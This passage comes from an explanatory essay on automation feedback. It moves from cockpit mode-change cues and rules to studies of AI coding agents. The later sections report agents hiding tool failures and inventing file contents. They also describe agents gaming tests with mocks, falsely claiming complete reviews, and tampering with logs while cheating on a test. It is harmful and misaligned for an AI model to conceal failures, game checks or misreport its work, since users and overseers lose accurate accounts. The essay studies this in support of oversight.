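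The instructors with only the visual labels noticed 83 percent of the mode changes, even though detecting them was part of their task. Both groups with the vibrating device noticed nearly all of them. They responded to one kind of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster. The advantage was greatest when the pilots were busy managing the automation, which matters because real crews are most likely to miss a change then. Sklar and Sarter found no harm to the pilots' other visual tasks.

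Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm wearing the device, for example to move a control. A real cockpit also shakes, and the simulator could not show how much that would hide the signal.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, ran a similar experiment with instructor pilots and visual signals. One group had the ordinary mode labels, another had a more conspicuous version, and a third had a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots using either new display detected more changes and responded faster than those with the ordinary labels. But pilots using the new displays still missed a considerable number of changes when their workload was high. Sarter reports a follow-up study that helps explain these misses. People detected fewer peripheral signals against a moving background with similar colours, which modern cockpit screens usually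 have.

The signals could also indicate the kind of mode change. In the vibration study, a buzz on the inner wrist meant one kind and a buzz on the outer wrist meant another. Pilots misread 7 of 168, or about 4 percent. In the peripheral study, colour distinguished the two kinds, and pilots misread only 1 of 576. The 576 include changes the pilots missed altogether and so could not misread, which makes the colours look somewhat more reliable than they were.

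A later experiment tested signals that carried more information. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, had 30 engineering students check sums on a screen while supervising a simulated water system. A flashing circle or a vibration on the finger showed that the water system needed attention. The signal's position identified one of three subsystems, its pulse rate showed how important the task was, and its length showed how long the task would take.

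Students noticed 99.2 percent of both the flashing circles and the vibrations, compared with 83.3 percent of the small exclamation marks in the ordinary display. However, they understood the circles and vibrations less well.

| What the signal conveyed | Correctly interpreted |
|---|---|
| Which subsystem | 95.1% |
| How important | 88.2% |
| How long it would take | 83.1% |
| All three | 70.7% |

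If mistakes about the three items were independent, students would have understood all three in about 70 percent of cases (0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831), which is almost the same as the actual result. Each item added to the signal therefore brought its own errors, and students partly misunderstood nearly a third of the signals. Importance was the most useful item for deciding what to do. As Hameed and colleagues had instructed, the students switched to most of the high-importance tasks (93.1 percent) and few of the low-importance ones (1.3 percent). Most of their switching errors came from misreading the signal.

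These experiments give good evidence that a cue outside central vision can make people notice a change, but weaker evidence about how such cues would work in airline service. The participants knew that changes were coming and had to report them, and in the student experiment, half of the trials included a signal. The new signals in that experiment were also more conspicuous than the exclamation mark, so the choice of channel may not explain the whole difference. Research on driving supports the same conclusion, since drivers warned of a possible rear-end collision by vibration brake earlier than drivers given no warning. But that comparison does not show whether a light or sound would have worked equally well.

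Pilots also need to understand what they notice. Some of the 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the flight. A buzz on the wrist would not have helped them unless it led them to a display that showed the consequence. In the descent example, a vibration when the automation leaves the path could draw the pilot's eyes to the side view, where the gap between the lines would show why it had occurred.

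If nearly all cues came as vibrations on the wrist, pilots might become worse at noticing lights, because people are slower to notice a signal in a channel where they do not expect one. Sound is also limited because pilots already listen to the radio and each other. In an experiment by McFarlane that Sarter cites, people who had to respond to an interruption immediately dealt with the new task promptly but made more mistakes in the one they had left. When they could choose when to respond, they did continuous tasks more accurately but risked leaving the new task too long. A mode change that will matter in three minutes therefore needs a signal that the pilot can notice and briefly put off responding to.

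### Controls that move with the automation

In older cockpits, the automation operated the same controls as the pilots, which gave them some touch and peripheral signals that no one had to design. According to Sarter, manufacturers have removed some of these signals without thoroughly studying the effect.

Boeing and Airbus differ in whether the pilot's controls move when the automation acts. On most Boeing airliners, motors move the throttle levers when the automatic throttle changes the engine power, and the control column moves with the autopilot. On Airbus's computer-controlled aircraft, the levers normally stay in a fixed notch while the computer changes the power, and the sidestick does not follow the autopilot's commands. An Airbus pilot therefore has to read the engine display to notice a power change that a Boeing pilot may feel or see from the corner of an eye.

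*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the two design philosophies and concludes that each has its own risks. The manufacturers' accident records could not show which kind of control is better, because the aircraft also differ in their displays, protections and training.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) recently raised the loss of such signals again in a paper about trim, reported by African Pilot (2026). IFALPA argues that computer-controlled flight has simplified many tasks but made some of the aircraft's behaviour less transparent. In several cases, crews did not know that their aircraft was significantly out of trim until the situation had become serious.

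The Delft icing experiment gives the best evidence that a moving control can help. Most of the pilots who chose to rest their hands on the control column noticed trouble before the stall, while most of the others did not. Those with their hands on the column could feel the signal without having to look for it.

But a control's unusual movement can be hard to distinguish when the control also moves in normal operation, as the trim wheel on the 737 MAX did. A control can also move too gradually for anyone to notice, as the control wheel did in Norman's simulator session.

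A control can also mislead by staying still. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco with its automatic throttle in "HOLD" mode. The pilot flying expected the system to maintain speed, but in that mode it did not, and the levers stayed at idle while the aircraft slowed. It hit a seawall short of the runway. The levers would have moved if the automation had been adding power, so their stillness was a sign of trouble, but levers also stay still at idle during much of a normal descent.

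### Shared control

Engineers can make a control convey more by letting the person and the automation hold it together. In a car with this kind of shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle that the automation prefers, and the driver can go along with it or resist. A simple version makes the motor behave like a spring:

turning force at the wheel = *K* × (angle the automation wants − actual angle)

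The constant *K* is the stiffness of the spring. In an invented example, *K* is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, and the automation is trying to steer 10 degrees left around a parked van while the driver holds the wheel straight. The driver feels a pull of 0.2 × 10 = 2 newton-metres to the left. On an ordinary steering wheel, this is about as much force at the rim as it takes to hold up a one-litre bottle of water. The driver can easily resist it but can feel the direction of the turn it is attempting, and roughly how far it would go, without looking at a screen.

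Tripling the stiffness *K* would triple the pull, so the driver would feel the automation's intention more clearly but would also have to work harder to overrule it. In this design, feedback and authority rise together, a relationship that Norman and Woods wanted and that an ordinary autopilot lacks. A designer who wants to add emphasis without adding authority could use a brief vibration.

The driver feels the pull only when they and the automation disagree. If both are following a faded lane marking in the wrong direction, the driver feels the wheel turn but no resistance. The pull also doesn't indicate the automation's reason for steering, so a driver who feels a pull to the left cannot tell from it whether the automation has detected a van or misread a shadow. A driver who lets go of the wheel loses the signal, which is a serious limitation if the automation works well enough that people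 are tempted to let go.

### Displays of what comes next

Wheels and levers show what the automation is doing now. Pilots also asked what it would do next, and researchers have tried to build displays that show this. Two years before Woods and Sarter called for a vertical profile display, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) described one built at MIT in response to reports of pilots losing track of modes. Some airliners now have a side-view display, but a drawing of the flight path does not necessarily show when the automation will change mode.

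Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed an "interpreter" display that would show the automation's actual behaviour in a simple graphical form, so that pilots could see what it is doing now and what it will do next. Mumaw designed the display as an extra screen that an airline could add to an existing cockpit, leaving the original mode labels in place.

Mumaw chose an add-on for economic reasons. A few earlier redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces. Manufacturers want pilots who are qualified on one model to be able to fly its successor without a new qualification. A redesigned cockpit puts that at risk, and it makes certification less certain and training more expensive. He reports only an initial evaluation of the interpreter, which does not show that it would prevent surprises in service.

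The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost control and found that 15 involved a lack of awareness of the state of the aircraft's systems. The team's research plan, *SE208*, calls for intuitive displays of the current and expected future state of automated systems, and for a way for crews to see which data the autopilot, the flight controls and the main instruments are using. This would address Mumaw's item about valid data. The 737 MAX crews lacked this information when a single bad sensor produced several apparently separate problems.

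These displays mostly concern one automated system. Modern cockpits have several, and an action by one can trigger a response from another. Woods (2025) proposes "What's Next" diagrams to help people anticipate and track what a whole group of software agents will do, given the other events under way. Each diagram combines a picture with a calculation of the coming steps. A user could start from one agent and look outwards, or look at everything happening in a region, and could change how far ahead the diagram extends.

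For the late runway change described earlier, such a diagram might show that entering the new runway will delete two altitude limits, that the automation will then start a steeper descent, and that the aircraft will reach its speed limit three minutes later. The pilot could see the deletion before confirming the entry. An ordinary moving map would show the new route but not these consequences.

Woods applies the diagrams to an automation surprise and provides an online demonstration. He acknowledges that the examples so far are custom-made and that nobody has tools to produce them for large systems. He gives no results from crews who used them, so the diagrams are a promising way to show future actions, but there is no evidence yet that they help pilots notice more or understand the automation better.

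Calculating the automation's next step may be the harder part, because it often depends on the wind, the controller and the pilots themselves. A diagram that shows a single future may make it look more certain than it is, while one that shows every possible branch leaves the crew to sort through them at the busiest time. A workable compromise would be to show what will happen if nobody intervenes and mark the one or two events most likely to change it.

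### What the rules require

American law already requires some of this. eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, which the FAA adopted in May 2013, applies to the equipment that airliner crews use from their seats. Any behaviour of the equipment that matters to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Manufacturers must show that each item meets the requirements both alone and in combination with the others. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator EASA, contains almost the same wording.

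The FAA explains what it means by this in its advisory circular *AC 25.1302-1* (2013). A qualified crew must be able to know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. These are nearly the same questions Wiener heard from pilots in the 1980s. The crew need to know how to use the system and what its limits are, but they don't need to know its computer code.

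In the circular's example, a controller assigns a new altitude. The crew need to know which modes are active, how they can reach the new altitude, how to select one of those options, and how to tell that the aircraft is responding as expected. The FAA also writes that regulators used to accept designs known to contribute to errors, reasoning that training or procedures would compensate, and that this approach is often inappropriate.

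One part of the rule is narrower than the research would suggest. It requires equipment to make crews aware of the effects of *their own* actions where safety depends on that awareness, which fits indirect mode changes poorly. These changes must still be predictable and unambiguous, and a separate rule quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation requires the indications of autopilots and related systems to minimise confusion about their behaviour. But a manufacturer could argue that a trained crew can predict a change, even if busy crews often fail to notice it. The rule sets no measurable standard, such as the share of crews who must detect a mode change within ten seconds.

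The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) addresses future aircraft with more automation. It assigns each automated task, rather than the whole aircraft, to one of four categories.

| Category | What the automation does | Does the pilot have to monitor it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps the pilot do the task | Yes |
| Supervised | Does the task, and the pilot can take over | Yes |
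| Alternative | Does the task alone in some conditions, and the pilot does it in others | Not while it is operating |
| Autonomous | Does the task in all conditions, and the pilot has no means of doing it | No |

The need for feedback is clearest in the supervised category, where the pilot must recognise undesired behaviour in time to correct it. Alternative automation may be harder to design displays for, because the pilot is allowed to stop watching but must take the task back when conditions exceed what the automation can handle. The crew would therefore need early warning that this limit is approaching, and enough information to catch up.

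Under the framework, manufacturers should reduce the number of modes, settings and combinations that pilots have to manage, but this simplicity "should not mask complexity of the underlying system". For example, a cockpit with a single "descend and land" button would have fewer modes to display, but it could surprise the crew just as badly if the button started a dozen hidden modes. Under the framework, designers should also consider what information and controls a pilot would need in unforeseen conditions.

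The FAA shares the critics' objection to the teammate metaphor. It wants manufacturers to treat automation as a tool and to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because they can give people a false idea of what a system can do. Its framework is a set of guiding principles offered as a first step, so it does not require manufacturers to build any particular display.

The FAA's other recent document, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), covers AI tools for different users, namely air traffic controllers, traffic managers and maintenance staff. These tools generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. The guidance, which Sarter co-wrote, does not set requirements for cockpits.

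*Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), a position paper from the pilots' federation IFALPA, covers every system that can move the flight controls or change the thrust. It says pilots should always know the status of these systems. When a system reconfigures itself in a way that affects the flight path, the cockpit should show this clearly, and the pilots should be able to undo or override the change immediately. They should also be able to disengage a malfunctioning system completely with a simple, intuitive procedure.

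The demand for visible reconfiguration closes the gap in the American rule because it applies whether or not a pilot's action caused the change. The demand for an immediate way to undo the change adds directability. If the computer deleted an altitude limit during a runway change, it would have to show the deletion, and the crew could restore the limit with one action.

IFALPA represents pilots, who have an interest in keeping final authority. Its paper does not say how to show so many changes without overloading the crew. An airliner may change mode several times in the last minutes of an approach, and the pilots expect most of these changes. Signaling every change equally strongly would repeat the problem of the constant trim noise. A designer would still have to decide which changes need a vibration, which need only a new line on the side view, and which the crew can safely learn about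 later.

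## Does AI that can talk solve the problem?

In 1989, Norman thought feedback like a colleague's would have to wait for machines intelligent enough to notice when they were working unusually hard and mention it naturally. He also wanted the feedback to adapt to the problem and the people involved.

Much of what he thought was missing now exists. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a list of fuel levels and settings, conclude that tank 3 should not be emptying when only tank 2 is feeding the engines, and explain this in a sentence. Nobody has to program a check for that fault in advance. Language models also run as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result and chooses the next action. At the end it writes the user a message about what it did.

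An AI that can make a useful remark will not necessarily make it. To keep people informed, an agent has to recognize when it is having trouble and give accurate reports that people can absorb. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software, because the programs that run them log their actions and researchers can compare the logs with what the agents told users.

### Silent workarounds

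Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. In some tasks, the user asked a question about an attached file, but the tool for opening it did not work. The agent only had to report the failure. Kimi-k2 answered without mentioning it in 97.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of the 11 models, at 27.5 percent.

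In other tasks, the agent could not open the requested file but could open one with a similar name in the same folder. GLM-4.5 used the other file without telling the user in 90 percent of cases. When agents could not download a document, several made up its contents and saved them as if they were the download. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it disclosed what it had done, so these figures measure concealment, not workarounds. Changing the instructions reduced the problem only slightly. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study.

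Agents can also make a test easier to pass. If code depends on something inconvenient to use in a test, such as a payment service, programmers may replace it with a stand-in called a mock. This is normal practice, but a mock can return whatever the test expects, even if the real service would not. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 and found that agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests and add mocks. The study did not assess whether the mocks were bad.

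*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) did examine their quality, using six language models, three coding agents and 165 examples from real projects. It recorded 660 failures in mocks and the checks around them, all hidden by passing tests. More rounds of repair produced many more tests that ran, but no matching improvement in how closely the mocks resembled the real components.

This resembles an autopilot silently compensating for a leak, except that the goal is a passing test instead of level wings. Adding rounds of repair is like making the autopilot more responsive, which holds the aircraft steadier but doesn't reduce the leak.

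Agents differ from autopilots in important ways, however. An autopilot countering a fuel leak does keep the aircraft level until it can no longer compensate, whereas an agent that invents the contents of a file has not done the task at all and only appears to have succeeded. The agent also has no fixed limit at which it must hand over control, so the problem may come to light only when somebody relies on the result. The autopilots in Norman's incidents had no way to report the problem, but an agent writes the user a message and can leave the problem out.

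The agent may have noticed the failure even though it didn't report it. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the broken tools returned error messages, so the model had evidence of the failure. Models can also find many discrepancies between reports and the work when asked. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra other agents' reports and the records of their work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found about 60 percent of those the researchers had identified. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the agents that wrote the reports, so those agents might not have done as well.

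In practice, people notice many of the AI's mistakes themselves. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Most conversations did not show how the problem ended. Where they did, the agent corrected itself in 3 percent of cases and needed the developer to object in 91 percent. These figures understate self-correction, because the study left out problems that agents fixed before anyone complained. For malformed commands, which often produce an immediate error message, the share of self-corrections rose to 20 percent. An error message can therefore prompt an agent to try something else, but it may not prompt the agent to tell anyone about the error.

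Norman had worried about the opposite fault, a machine that comments on everything. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 6,623 failures described by users. In 4.2 percent of them, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2 percent it asked after being told to proceed. Users may be more likely to report damage than an unnecessary question, so the true difference could be smaller.

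### Reports that do not match the work

The control wheel in Norman's incidents was easy to overlook, but its position showed what the autopilot was doing. An agent's message has no such physical connection to its actions. The model writes the message like any other text, and the message can be false.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when nothing is broken. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example for security flaws in a billing service, and to explain what the review had covered. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user in those incomplete reviews, for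 five of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Reviews that were incomplete | Of these, agent claimed to have read everything | Agent did not mention the gap | Agent admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
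| GLM-5.3 | 60.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users at least knew that the review was unfinished.

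These rates probably do not apply to easier work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The results also do not show an intention to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies the same kind of false report, defines it as a mismatch between the report and the recorded actions. This definition suits a supervisor because a false report misinforms them whatever its cause.

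Norman thought that designers neglected feedback mainly because automation worked without it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may discourage honest feedback in language models, though they did not test this. Developers train models partly by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. If the rater cannot check the work, an agent that admits to leaving some of it undone may score lower than one that claims to have finished. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

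False claims are also common in everyday work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. In one session, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version, so the agent's correct health reading did not show that the fix was live.

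Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final messages in 5,851 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, and on average the message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is desirable, since users don't want a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, although reports matched what agents had done when they followed their plans, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan. A user who remembers the plan may therefore be reassured by an inaccurate report.

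This measure is rough because a typical report contains only four claims, and it does not measure whether the agents were wrong about the outcome. Some agents did report results they had never checked. One reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

Inaccurate reporting made up 23 percent of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. Its share grew over time even as agents caused fewer problems overall, which suggests that reporting improved more slowly than programming. But the growth was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of tool they studied, so part of it may reflect a change in which tools people used. Tang and colleagues took part of their data from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that was also used by Yang and colleagues and by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the three studies support one another less than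 independent studies would.

The closest equivalent to the control wheel is the log of actions, because the surrounding software normally writes it, not the model. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and about 91 percent of its alarms were correct. This is much better than trusting the report, but the checker still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

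The log is trustworthy only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Agents that expected someone to inspect their records tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

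### When more talk reduces awareness

Even if an agent notices every problem and reports it truthfully, people still have to take in the reports while doing their own work. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed a Microsoft employee who had asked an AI tool for a summary and received a new nine-page document. Showing people the full log instead can also burden them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found basic action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

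The problem becomes more complicated when an agent talks to a whole team. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that more than 20 teams used at a large technology company. It could read team chats and documents, file bug reports, and join a conversation without being asked. Over five months it sent more than 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

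One participant said that when someone asked for help in the team chat and the agent replied, colleagues stopped responding because "they assume someone is handling it". Before the team had the agent, an unanswered request would have shown everyone that the person still needed help. The agent's reply removed that sign without solving the problem, so the team knew less than if the agent had not replied.

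Even small signals could cause confusion. People in the company used emoji reactions to show that they had seen a message or handled a request. When the agent added reactions, another participant had to work out what they meant. The agent also treated differences between successive versions of a document as contradictions and left many comments about them. Developers found a series of notifications the next morning and lost time checking problems that did not exist.

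The agent could also reduce conversation among people. Some participants felt watched, and some moved sensitive discussions to private chats without it. One suspected that his team was using its shared chat less. This is a serious problem if constant talk keeps a team informed and catches errors, as Hutchins found among navigators. Even with the agent's added messages, the team may end up with less useful information if people respond by saying less to one another.

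The study does not show how common these effects are. Only one participant described colleagues wrongly assuming that a request was being handled, and the researchers did not measure response times with and without the agent. The agent also helped some people. In one case, it found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, which a technical lead then approved. The agent was useful when it brought relevant information to someone who needed it, but it did not reliably recognise when to stay out of a conversation.

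### Plans that keep changing

Even a true and well-timed report can soon be out of date. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using the theory of team situation awareness. According to the theory, team members coordinate well when they perceive the same important signs, understand them in compatible ways and expect similar things to happen next. When their views diverge, they compare what they know and correct the differences.

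Lou and colleagues argue that this process assumes fairly stable partners. An AI agent may change its plan in the middle of a task or give a fluent explanation with little evidence behind it. It may also behave differently from one session to the next because the developer has updated the model or the agent has stored new information about the user.

For example, suppose a user and an agent agree to repair a database without deleting any records. An hour later, the agent decides that rebuilding the database would be quicker. The user's understanding of the plan is now out of date. If the agent's next update reports progress on the original plan, the user will become more confident in that understanding. Lou and colleagues therefore warn that people can share an understanding with an agent and still lose effective oversight of it.

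Their paper is a theoretical commentary, with no experiment to show how often this happens. The findings about abandoned plans give its argument some support. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents dropped about 28 percent of their planned steps on average, and their reports drifted back towards the plan. But sessions with larger departures from the plan were no more likely to need later changes to the agent's code. Changing a plan is often sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the agent makes an important change without telling the person responsible.

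Pilots faced a milder version of this problem when automation changed modes without a direct command. An airliner has a fixed set of modes, and its manufacturer can document what triggers each one, but nobody can list in advance every plan that a language-model agent might adopt. A display of the agent's next steps would therefore have to update as its plans change.

### A familiar pattern with larger consequences

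In slides from December 2025, Woods argues that AI agents repeat the pattern he studied in cockpits. As machines become more capable, people give them more authority. The machines will sometimes act on a wrong assessment of the situation, as MCAS did. Because they can do more, they can do more harm before anyone understands what is happening.

Woods adds that modern systems depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. He points to the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, when one breakdown took down many seemingly unrelated services. An agent inside such a network could affect people who did not know it was there. He also thinks that developers overestimate how well their systems work and underestimate how often exceptions occur in the real world. Explanations may not make up for this, because in a study he cites, an AI's explanations did not improve how well people and the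 machine performed together.

His case rests mostly on aviation and computer outages, so it is a prediction about AI agents based on older systems. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 fits the prediction. Ordinary coding sessions are less alarming. In 90.5 percent of the 16,118 episodes Tang and colleagues found, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. The agent caused damage that was hard to reverse in just 11 episodes.

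But those developers were present to object. Tang and colleagues also found that damage spread further with command-line agents, which people tend to give broader tasks, than with assistants built into a code editor. Of the episodes that damaged a system, 7.8 percent affected something outside the project with command-line agents, compared with 1.6 percent with editor assistants. The two groups also used different products for different work, so greater authority may not explain the whole difference.

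Agents now supervise other agents too, which makes their work harder to follow. Woods warns that people will need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. Smyth and colleagues tested part of this arrangement by requiring six models to delegate some of their file reviews to other agents. The models then opened more of the files. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent in charge misled the user in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. A user who receives only that agent's summary cannot tell which files the other agents read or whether it checked their work.
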